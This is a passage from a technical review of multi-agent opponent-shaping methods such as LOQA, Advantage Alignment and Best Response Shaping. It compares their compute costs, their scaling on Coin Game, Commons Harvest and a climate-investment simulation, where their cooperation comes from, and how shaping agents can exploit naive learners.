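| POLA | Coin Game | 8 hours | A100 |
| Best Response Shaping | Prisoner's dilemma | About 1 hour | A100 |
| Best Response Shaping | Coin Game | 48 hours | Half an A100 |
| LOQA | Prisoner's dilemma | 15 minutes | A100 |
| LOQA | Coin Game | 2 hours (main text) or 15 minutes (appendix) | A100 |
| Advantage Alignment | Prisoner's dilemma | 50 minutes | A100 |
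| Advantage Alignment | Coin Game | 30 minutes | A100 |
| Advantage Alignment | Negotiation | 1 hour | A100 |
| Advantage Alignment | Commons Harvest | 24 hours | L40S |
| Advantage Alignment | Climate investment | 4 hours | L40S |

The LOQA paper gives two figures for LOQA's time on the Coin Game, one for each of two conflicting sets of training settings. By one figure LOQA was four times as fast as POLA, and by the other it was 32 times as fast. The POLA time also comes from the LOQA team.

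Best Response Shaping was the slowest method in the Coin Game. It took 48 hours on half an A100, or about 24 hours on a whole one, which is three times as long as POLA. A method that avoids LOLA's derivatives can therefore still be slow if it replaces them with enough simulation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* reports about 48 A100-hours per seed, but that figure counts half an A100 as a whole one.

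These times don't show that Advantage Alignment is faster than LOQA. Advantage Alignment took 30 minutes in the Coin Game, between LOQA's two figures. It took longer than LOQA in the prisoner's dilemma, where it trained a recurrent network instead of LOQA's five numbers. Duque and colleagues claim that it needs less computation than earlier shaping methods. The formulas make that plausible in LOQA's case, but they didn't time the two methods under the same conditions.

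### Larger boards in the Coin Game

The LOQA team tested LOQA, POLA and M-FOS on boards from three by three to seven by seven, with three seeds of each method per size. On a larger board the players are further from the coins, so an agent that wants to retaliate for a stolen coin may have to walk several steps first. Random exploration is less likely to discover such a sequence. The number of possible positions, counting the places of both players and the coin and the coin's colour, also grows from about 1,500 to about 235,000.

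Rewards per step fall on larger boards because players take longer to reach a coin. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore multiplied each agent's average reward per step by the greatest possible distance between a player and a coin, which is 2 on the smallest board and 6 on the largest. They then recorded how long each run took to reach three thresholds, each with one condition for cooperation and one for resistance to exploitation.

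| Threshold | Normalised return against each other | Normalised return against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 0.05 | At least −1.2 |
| Medium | At least 0.1 | At least −0.5 |
| Strong | At least 0.2 | At least −0.2 |

All LOQA runs met the strong threshold on boards up to six by six, and two of the three met it on the seven-by-seven board. POLA and M-FOS met it only on the three-by-three board. POLA failed in all twelve of its runs on larger boards, so chance differences between seeds can't explain the gap. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster than the other two methods.

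The thresholds are easier to meet than their names suggest. On the three-by-three board, an unconditional cooperator averages −0.31 per step against Always Defect, or −0.62 after normalisation. That meets the weak threshold, so reaching it quickly isn't evidence that an agent has learned to reciprocate. The strong threshold does require retaliation, but the score it requires for cooperation is less than a third of what two unconditional cooperators earn on that board. Best Response Shaping wasn't in the test, but its published scores would narrowly miss the strong threshold, because its −0.11 per step against Always Defect is −0.22 after normalisation.

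Aghajohari and colleagues also chose the thresholds based on the results. They set the weak and medium ones so that every method would pass, and the strong one high because LOQA earned much more than the other methods on large boards. Each recorded time is when a run first crossed a threshold, and the run may have fallen below it later.

The bigger problem is that POLA and M-FOS used the settings from their public code on every board, though those settings were chosen for the small one. LOQA also used its small-board settings throughout, except for the batch size. This is a reasonable test of how well a method transfers to a new board, but it can't show what POLA or M-FOS would achieve after a proper search for better settings. POLA in particular might need more look-ahead steps or larger batches when retaliation takes longer.

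POLA also ran for 10 hours and LOQA for at most two. If LOQA learns ten times faster, 10 hours of POLA training is equivalent to one hour of LOQA training, so some POLA runs may have needed more time. In that case, LOQA's practical advantage would be speed rather than an ability to succeed where POLA can't.

The M-FOS result calls for some caution because Lee and colleagues found that M-FOS did better in their Coin Game check than its original paper had reported, which suggests that its performance depends a good deal on the implementation. They didn't vary the board size, so LOQA's results on larger boards have no independent check. LOQA seems to keep working on boards where POLA fails with its default settings, but it is unknown how much of the gap would remain after tuning.

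### Seven players and pixel input

Commons Harvest, from the Melting Pot 2.0 collection of multi-agent test environments, is a much bigger step up than a seven-by-seven board. Seven agents share six bushes with different numbers of apples, and an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so agents that eat too fast destroy their own food supply. But if one agent holds back, another may strip the bush.

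Each agent sees only an image of its immediate surroundings, so it has to remember what the others did earlier. Duque and colleagues used a small convolutional network to process the images and a three-layer transformer for memory. They give the length of this memory as 30 steps in the main text and 15 in the appendix. In every training game, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions from the buffer.

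For evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two exploiters that harvest greedily. Duque and colleagues averaged the return of the five copies and rescaled it:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{exploiter}}-R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a random agent and $R_{\text{exploiter}}$ that of a self-interested baseline agent trained for a billion steps. A score of 0 thus means no better than random play and a score of 1 means as good as the exploiter baseline. Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, with 1.78 in one and 1.48 in the other. The best baselines averaged 0.94, among them ordinary PPO, which reached 1.15 in one scenario. PPO on summed rewards averaged only 0.39, presumably because agents that care about everyone's apples are easy prey for exploiters.

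The exploiter's own published score is 0.83, although the formula should give it exactly 1. Perhaps Duque and colleagues took the scale from a different run of that agent. This makes it harder to convert 1.63 into apples, but it doesn't affect the ranking, because every method's return is rescaled in the same way.

A more serious limitation is that 1.63 is the score of the best of ten seeds. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of a Melting Pot contest, where the aim is to submit one good agent. They don't report the other nine scores, so the result shows that Advantage Alignment can find a good policy in this game, but not how reliably it does so. The paper also doesn't make clear whether all the baselines were selected in the same way, though the margin is large enough that selection alone probably doesn't explain it.

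The bush-guarding agents that Duque and colleagues trained with $\beta=1$ achieved the score of 1.63. Their solution is closer to private property than to tit-for-tat, because an agent that controls a bush bears the full loss if it strips it, and so has a selfish reason to eat slowly. There are six bushes for seven agents, so presumably at least one agent has no bush of its own.

The need to tune $\beta$ makes scaling harder, even if a single update takes little compute. Halving $\beta$ made most agents greedy, and doubling it led most of them to share the bushes in a way that greedy newcomers could exploit, so a new game requires a search over its values. If each seed takes the stated 24 hours, ten seeds take 240 processor-hours for one value of $\beta$ and 720 for the three values in this experiment.

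### Climate investment with up to twenty agents

In February 2026, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, an economic simulation that Hou and colleagues published in 2025. Most of the researchers were from the Advantage Alignment team. By default, InvestESG simulates five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, every investor chooses which companies to hold and splits its capital equally among them. Each company chooses what share $u_t$ of its capital to spend on mitigation, which reduces future climate damage.

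A company that holds capital $K$ after the investors have moved their money ends the year with

$$K_{t+1}=(1-u_t)(1+g)(1-X_tL)\,K,$$

where $g$ is the normal rate of market growth, $X_t$ is the number of climate disasters that year (from 0 to 3) and $L$ is the share of capital that each disaster destroys. The three types of disaster are extreme heat, heavy rain and drought. The yearly probability of a disaster of type $e$ is

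$$P^e_t=P^e_0+\frac{\mu_e\,t}{1+\alpha\lambda_e U_t}.$$

Here $U_t$ is the total that all companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\mu_e$ sets how fast the risk grows without mitigation, and $\lambda_e$ sets how effective the spending is. The researchers added the factor $\alpha$, which is 1 in the original simulation. Each company pays for its own mitigation, but the lower risk benefits every company, so this looks like a typical social dilemma.

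With the original settings, however, it didn't behave like one. The researchers trained PPO agents with and without ESG incentives, which reward sustainable investment. Total wealth and mitigation hardly changed, even when the incentives were so strong that investors practically ignored profit. When companies followed the original cooperative strategy of spending 0.5% of their capital on mitigation, the market's total wealth was about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for PPO agents, because mitigation was too ineffective to pay for itself even for the group as a whole.

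The researchers therefore looked for conditions that would create a dilemma. They proved for a simplified model, in which investors never move their money, that some value of $\lambda$ makes mitigation unprofitable for each company but profitable for all of them together. At $\lambda=0$ mitigation is a loss for everybody, and at a high enough value it is profitable even for a selfish company. The group always gains more than the company that pays, because the others benefit for free. So as $\lambda$ rises, mitigation becomes profitable for the group before it does for any single company, and the dilemma exists between those two points.

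The proof doesn't establish which values of $\alpha$ fall in that range. The researchers tried 1, 50, 70 and 100 in the full simulation and chose 70, where agents with different incentives differed most clearly. In a separate experiment with one company and one investor, the company began to mitigate much more at about $\alpha=30$. In the simplified model, a company's private gain from mitigation is proportional to its share of all capital. If the lone company started with as much capital as five companies combined, five equal companies would each begin to mitigate out of self-interest at about $\alpha=150$, and $\alpha=70$ would fall in the range where the dilemma exists. But the researchers don't state how much capital the lone company had.

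Hou and colleagues had calibrated the simulation so that mitigation of $2.3 trillion a year would limit warming to 1.5 °C. Since the risk depends on the product $\alpha\lambda_e U_t$, raising $\alpha$ to 70 cuts the cost of the same protection to one seventieth, or about $33 billion a year. This is a legitimate way to build a test problem for learning algorithms, but it's a poor basis for the researchers' suggestion that the results could inform climate policy, because they found no dilemma in the calibrated version.

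In the modified simulation, Advantage Alignment agents without ESG incentives ended with more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, including those with incentives. They reduced the final climate risk, meaning the chance of at least one disaster in a year, to 0.48. This is the lowest possible value, reached when mitigation has removed all the added risk. They also spent less on mitigation than any PPO group. According to the researchers, the Advantage Alignment agents invested only when the risk peaked and shared the costs, while PPO agents invested erratically throughout.

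The PPO agents without incentives spent too much on mitigation, which is hard to reconcile with a social dilemma, where selfish agents should spend too little and leave it to others. With $\alpha=70$, fairly small amounts may already bring the risk close to its minimum, and anything beyond that is wasted. Exploration may also have caused some of the overspending, since random variation around zero spending can only go upwards. Advantage Alignment clearly produced the more efficient policy, but part of its lead seems to come from avoiding waste rather than overcoming selfishness.

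Advantage Alignment also spread capital more evenly across companies, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. PPO gradually concentrated it in a few. However, the runs differed in more than the shaping term. All companies in the Advantage Alignment runs shared one network and all investors shared another, while every PPO agent had its own. Companies that follow the same policy tend to end up about the same size, so the sharing may explain much of the equality. The researchers report that sharing made PPO worse and compared the best version of each method, which is a fair way to compare the methods but doesn't isolate the effect of opponent shaping.

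The most direct test of scale varied the number of agents from one company and one investor to ten of each, keeping the total starting capital the same. It compared Advantage Alignment with IPPO and MAPPO, two forms of PPO that maximised the sum of all agents' rewards. In IPPO each agent has its own critic, and in MAPPO a central critic sees global information during training. Neither form of PPO found the policy that maximises total wealth once there were more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment reached about the same high level of wealth at every size from two of each to ten of each, over ten seeds.

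The researchers suspect that agents trained to maximise total wealth end up with less of it because the sum becomes too noisy to learn from. With 20 agents, one company's decision accounts for a small part of the total, so its effect is hard to distinguish from those of the other 19 agents' decisions. Advantage Alignment also adds up the other agents' advantages, but it gives them less weight, so each agent's own result is easier to detect. This is plausible, but the sharing of networks could matter here too. At the largest size, Advantage Alignment trained two networks on the experience of ten agents each, while the published settings for PPO imply 20 separate networks. Running summed-reward PPO with shared networks would help to separate the two explanations.

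The comparison included no other opponent-shaping method. The researchers left out LOQA because it can't handle continuous actions, and M-FOS and Best Response Shaping because they take too long to run. They rated LOLA's running time as practical but excluded it because its results in simple games were weak and nobody had used it at this scale. The comparison shows that Advantage Alignment runs with 20 agents in about four hours and beats PPO in this simulation, but LOLA has not been tested in it.

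## Where does the cooperation come from, and what if the assumptions fail?

Some of the cooperation in these experiments comes from sources other than the shaping term. Best Response Shaping includes an update that amounts to training on shared rewards, and errors in Advantage Alignment's critics may push its agents towards cooperation early in training. The source matters because an agent trained on shared rewards learns to cooperate with anyone, while one trained with shaping learns to cooperate when that makes the opponent do something useful. An agent trained with shaping alone may exploit an opponent that can't shape back.

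### Self-play as shared reward

All three methods use self-play, but their updates assign credit differently. LOQA and Advantage Alignment credit each player's moves with that player's own return, while Best Response Shaping credits both players' moves with one player's return. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this second update is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to training on the sum of both players' rewards.

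A short version of the proof uses the chain rule. Both players have the parameters $\theta$, so $\theta$ appears twice in the return, and the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta V^1(\theta,\theta)=\big[\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big]_{\theta^1=\theta^2=\theta}.$$

Swapping the players changes nothing in a symmetric game. Player 2's effect on player 1's return therefore equals player 1's effect on player 2's return, and the gradient becomes

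$$\nabla_\theta V^1(\theta,\theta)=\big[\nabla_{\theta^1}(V^1+V^2)\big]_{\theta^1=\theta^2=\theta}.$$

For two random players in the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary policy gradient changes both $p$ and $q$ by −0.50 per round, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated and after it has defected. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so counting the other player's return adds 1.00 to each change, for a total of +0.50. Because $p$ and $q$ rise equally, the combined update teaches unconditional cooperation rather than reciprocity. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the two returns cancel and the combined update is zero.

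The self-play in LOQA and Advantage Alignment lacks the second part of the gradient. Without a shaping term, it is naive learning, which ends in defection, as it did when Piche and colleagues set $\beta=0$. So self-play alone can't explain why those agents cooperate.

### Best Response Shaping without self-play

Aghajohari and colleagues also trained agents without the self-play update. In the six-round prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to defect first and then copy the opponent's last move. This strategy scores one point more than tit-for-tat against the tree search, but it never cooperates with a copy of itself.

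When the researchers used exact returns instead of sampled games, the agents learned something close to an extortion strategy. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player using such a strategy can force a fixed ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection. If the ratio is three to one in a long game without discounting, an extorter facing an opponent who always cooperates will cooperate in five rounds out of seven. The extorter averages −0.71 and the opponent averages −1.57. The opponent can't do better by defecting, because the ratio ties its gains to the extorter's. Two extorters who meet both end up at −2, the payoff for mutual defection.

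The Coin Game agents trained without self-play behaved similarly. They earned a lot against the tree-search opponent, which earned considerably less than it did against the standard agents. The tree-search opponent still did better than Always Defect, so some cooperation benefited it, but it had to cooperate a great deal to get a little cooperation in return. The agents also exploited Always Cooperate and didn't cooperate with each other.

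The Coin Game comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of self-play, because the runs without it also used a higher learning rate for the agent and a buffer of 2,048 past agents instead of 512. Each setup also had only three seeds. But the prisoner's dilemma runs support the same conclusion, and the result is what we would expect from the two-level objective. In Best Response Shaping, the best-response term leads the agent to retaliate, and the shared-reward update makes it willing to cooperate first.

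### LOQA and Advantage Alignment with parts removed

LOQA depends less on such additions. Aghajohari and colleagues removed self-play in one set of Coin Game runs and the buffer of past agents in another. They describe both as helpful but "not essential". With these additions, agents cooperated more with each other and lost less to Always Defect. Without self-play, agents performed close to the full method but cooperated somewhat less with each other. The researchers say the buffer makes training less variable because its contents change slowly.

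These runs suggest that LOQA's shaping term can produce most of the cooperation by itself. But removing self-play presumably left two separate networks that both learned with LOQA, so the runs don't show what happens when only one player shapes the other.

Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in the Coin Game by masking the four sign cases of its shaping term. They played ten seeds of each variant against ten seeds of every other agent and published the scores, but did not discuss which cases matter.

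The two random players give some idea of what to expect. If we set $\beta=1$ and count only the previous round, each case contributes 0.48 to the change in one probability. The cooperative and empathetic cases raise $p$, and the vengeful and spiteful cases lower $q$.

| Masked case | Total change in $p$ | Total change in $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.46 | −1.46 |
| Cooperative or empathetic | −0.02 | −1.46 |
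| Vengeful or spiteful | +0.46 | −0.98 |

At this starting point, masking either case with a good history stops the agent from learning to reward cooperation. Masking a case with a bad history does less harm, because the ordinary policy gradient already makes the agent cooperate less after a defection. The cases with a bad history could matter more later in training, when an agent that cooperates by default needs a reason to retaliate.

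### Cooperative bias

In February 2026, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* offered another explanation for Advantage Alignment's success. Let $C_t$ be the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages and $b$ its average over games, $b=\mathbb{E}[C_t]$. For two players, the modified advantage then splits into three parts:

$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,b\,A^2_t+\beta\gamma\,(C_t-b)\,A^2_t .$$

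The middle part weights the opponent's advantage by an amount that doesn't depend on what happened in the game. If $\beta\gamma b=1$, the first two parts together are exactly what an agent would use to maximise summed rewards. The last part depends on whether the game has gone better or worse than usual, so it is the part from which an agent can learn reciprocity.

With a perfect critic, advantages average zero, so $b=0$ and the middle part disappears. The researchers argue that $b$ is positive early in training. The critic learns from games played by slightly older policies. If the policies are improving, the critic underestimates what the current ones will earn, and its one-step error,

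$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

is positive on average. Generalised advantage estimation builds advantages out of these errors, so the advantages are positive on average too. Agents therefore start out partly maximising each other's rewards, which may keep them from settling into mutual defection. As the critic catches up, $b$ falls to zero and the bias fades.

The size of the effect depends on how far the critic lags. If it underestimates every state by the same amount $u$, the average one-step error is $(1-\gamma)u$. With the settings from the climate simulation, the opponent's advantage then gets a weight of about $0.27u$ in the middle of a long game, so $u$ would have to be about 3.7 points for the agent to weigh others' rewards as heavily as its own. A smaller weight can still make cooperation worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma, any weight above 0.5 does, because cooperating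 lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

The argument's weakest assumption is that returns rise. In a social dilemma, each player improves its policy in ways that lower the other's return. Two random players in the prisoner's dilemma average −1.5 per round and fall towards −2 as they learn to defect. A critic that lags behind this decline overestimates returns, which makes $b$ negative, and the middle term then rewards the agents for hurting each other. In the Coin Game with the usual penalty, two players who grab every coin average zero however quickly they learn to do it, so greedy learning produces no rise in returns for the critic to lag behind. The argument fits Commons Harvest and the climate simulation better, since agents there can probably raise everyone's return at first by becoming competent.

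The critic's initial predictions also affect cooperation. An untrained critic predicts values near zero, which is too high for the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so the initial bias works against cooperation. Adding 3 to every payoff would make the initial bias favor cooperation without changing the strategic situation. In the failed reproductions of Advantage Alignment, Lee and colleagues used payoffs that averaged −1.5 in one version and zero in the other, so neither version had this initial bias toward cooperation. If Duque and colleagues used positive payoffs, that might account for some of the difference in results.

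Other evidence suggests that cooperation doesn't need the bias. Piche and colleagues trained language models without a critic, with advantages that averaged zero from the beginning, and most runs still produced reciprocal agents. But a randomly initialised network might need more help because it starts further from tit-for-tat.

The February 2026 paper doesn't measure $b$ or train agents without the bias. An experiment to separate the two explanations would be cheap:

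1. Subtract the batch average from $C_t$ at every step. This removes the bias and keeps the shaping.
2. Replace $C_t$ with its batch average. This keeps the bias and removes the shaping.
3. Train the normal version for comparison, and record $b$ throughout.

Each trained agent should then play against Always Defect and against a new learner that trains against it. If the first version learns to cooperate and retaliate, shaping is enough. If the second version cooperates, defectors should be able to exploit it, and its cooperation should fade once the critic catches up. Only the normal version may work, because the bias sustains cooperation while shaping slowly widens the gap between $p$ and $q$. I find this fairly plausible for games where early learning raises returns, but much less plausible for the prisoner's dilemma.

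### What each method must know

The table lists what the training software needs to know about the opponent and how each method assumes the opponent behaves. DUOS is the method Lee and colleagues entered in their own tournament.

| Method | Information about the opponent | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters or a fitted model, rewards and learning rule | Takes one naive learning step |
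| Best Response Shaping | Rewards, plus a simulator that can restart from any state | Plays a best response |
| LOQA | Rewards or Q-values | Favours actions with high Q-values |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards | Favours actions with high Q-values and keeps learning |
| DUOS | Full access while it learns its update rule; only the opponent's moves afterwards | No fixed rule |

In a simulation, the opponent's rewards are readily available because the same program runs both players. Elsewhere, they can be hard to get. For example, a company may see a competitor's prices without knowing its profits. Agents trained with Best Response Shaping, LOQA or Advantage Alignment don't need the opponent's rewards to play, but they would need them to continue training.

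Two other approaches from 2026 need different information. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trains sequence models against a varied mix of opponents, so the agents learn to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves without assuming a learning rule. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* shapes the opponent through its beliefs, so it requires a model of them.

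If the opponent's rewards are hidden, the agent has to infer them from behaviour. None of the three 2024 papers tests this, but the Advantage Alignment formula shows which inference errors would matter.

Errors of scale are easy to correct. If the agent believes the opponent's rewards are twice their real size, the shaping term doubles, which has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A constant error in the opponent's advantage mostly averages out, because it doesn't favour any of the agent's moves over the others. But a constant error in the agent's own past advantages changes $b$, which makes the agent more generous or more spiteful regardless of what the opponent does.

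The worst error is a wrong idea of what the opponent wants. Suppose the agent assumes that a competitor wants profit when it wants market share. The agent might then retaliate by raising its own prices, giving the competitor more customers and rewarding the behaviour the agent meant to discourage. More data about the competitor's actions would help only if the agent also revised its assumption about the competitor's goal.

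### Opponents that don't respond as assumed

LOQA can't shape an opponent that doesn't act on something like Q-values, as Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge. The same limit applies to Advantage Alignment. Neither update tests whether the opponent changes its behaviour in response to rewards and punishments. M-FOS learns this by observing its opponent across many games.

This can lower the agent's return against an opponent that never learns. Suppose the opponent cooperates at random half the time, whatever the agent does. Tit-for-tat averages −1.5 per round against it, while permanent defection averages −1, so an agent that plays tit-for-tat loses half a point per round without changing the opponent's behaviour. The shaping term would still push the agent towards reciprocity, since it only uses the two players' advantages.

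Many of the opponents in training are past agents from the buffer, which are frozen and so can't learn from how the agent treats them. The shaping term is computed as if they could. This is probably useful in practice, because the buffer provides varied behaviour to practise on and the agent learns how to treat opponents that do learn. But the agent's reciprocity comes from an assumption built into the update, rather than from experience that reciprocity works.

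An opponent that learns from rewards can still be impossible to persuade if it cares too little about the future. When it cooperates once with a tit-for-tat player, it loses 1 point now and receives 2 in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.96, this is a net gain of 0.92. With a discount factor of 0.5, the opponent gains nothing, and below 0.5 it does better by defecting. LOQA and Advantage Alignment compute the opponent's values with the discount factor chosen for training, so an agent would overestimate its influence over an opponent whose discount factor is lower.

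### A finished policy or continued steering?

An agent can influence other agents in two ways after training. It can play a fixed policy such as tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation profitable for any agent that learns against it, or it can keep changing its policy in response to how the other agent learns. The second kind of agent can encourage cooperation for a while and then take advantage of it.

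The leagues for all three 2024 methods test only fixed policies. A good score shows that a policy can cooperate and retaliate, but not how a learning opponent would change after playing against it for a long time.

Best-response tests come closer to answering that question, but the 2024 papers on LOQA and Advantage Alignment don't include any. One could freeze each trained agent and train a new opponent against it until the opponent's return stops rising, then repeat this from several initial policies in case a run gets stuck in a local optimum.

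Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two kinds of influence. DUOS uses a trained network to update its policy after each match, based on what happened in that match. When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final policy alone gave the learner little reason to cooperate, so the earlier changes in DUOS's policy must have produced the cooperation in the original matches. By contrast, a learner would cooperate with tit-for-tat in such a replay, because it has the same reason to cooperate in the first match as in the last.

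### When only one agent shapes

LOQA and Advantage Alignment both derive their shaping terms from the agent's own return, and they use the opponent's advantage only to predict what the opponent will do. Whether the opponent benefits depends on what the agent needs to offer in exchange for cooperation.

A naive learner may cooperate in return for very little. If the agent always defects after a defection ($q=0$), the learner gains from cooperating as long as $p$ is above about 0.52. Just above that point, the learner's best policy is to cooperate in every round, even though the agent defects in almost half of them. The agent averages about −0.52, roughly what M-FOS earned against a naive learner. The learner averages about −1.96, barely better than the −2 of mutual defection.

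Shaping methods treated a naive learner differently in the tournament that Lee and colleagues ran. Rewards are averages per round in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each a reward of 1. LOLA and POLA used models of the opponent fitted to its moves, and the POLA entry was Lee and colleagues' own adaptation.

| Shaping method | Its reward | Naive learner's reward |
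|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |

LOLA came close to mutual cooperation. The other methods gained much more for themselves, and the learner did worse against DUOS than it would have with mutual defection. SHAPER, M-FOS and DUOS may exploit the learner because they train over many matches and so account for more of the opponent's learning. That can't be the whole explanation, since POLA also exploited the learner without training that way.

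The same skills can backfire when two exploiters meet. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER each earned about 3.9 per round against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 4, while the naive learner earned 0.98. Against each other they earned 0.06 and 0.26, because neither would swerve. If both had swerved, each would have earned 3. Lee and colleagues suggest that these methods learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners.

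In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% towards the end. But 40% of its initial training weight went to self-play, where each copy got credit for the average of both returns. The self-play update in Best Response Shaping shares rewards in much the same way. In both cases, agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves partly because training rewarded them for each other's success.

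Advantage Alignment might also exploit a naive learner, though its formula makes this hard to predict. Once the learner cooperates in every round, its behaviour no longer varies, so the shaping term stops consistently pushing the agent to reward cooperation. The ordinary policy gradient then lowers $p$. If $p$ falls below 0.52, the learner starts to defect, the agent's past advantages become informative again, and the shaping term pushes $p$ back up. $p$ could therefore hover near 0.52, where the agent gains the most at the learner's expense. A second Advantage Alignment agent would be harder to exploit because it would learn to retaliate.

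The published training runs don't test this prediction, because they pair Advantage Alignment agents with current or past versions of themselves. A direct test would train one Advantage Alignment agent alongside one naive learner, with both learning throughout, and compare their returns. Lee and colleagues' tournament would have included a similar match if Advantage Alignment had passed their reproduction checks.
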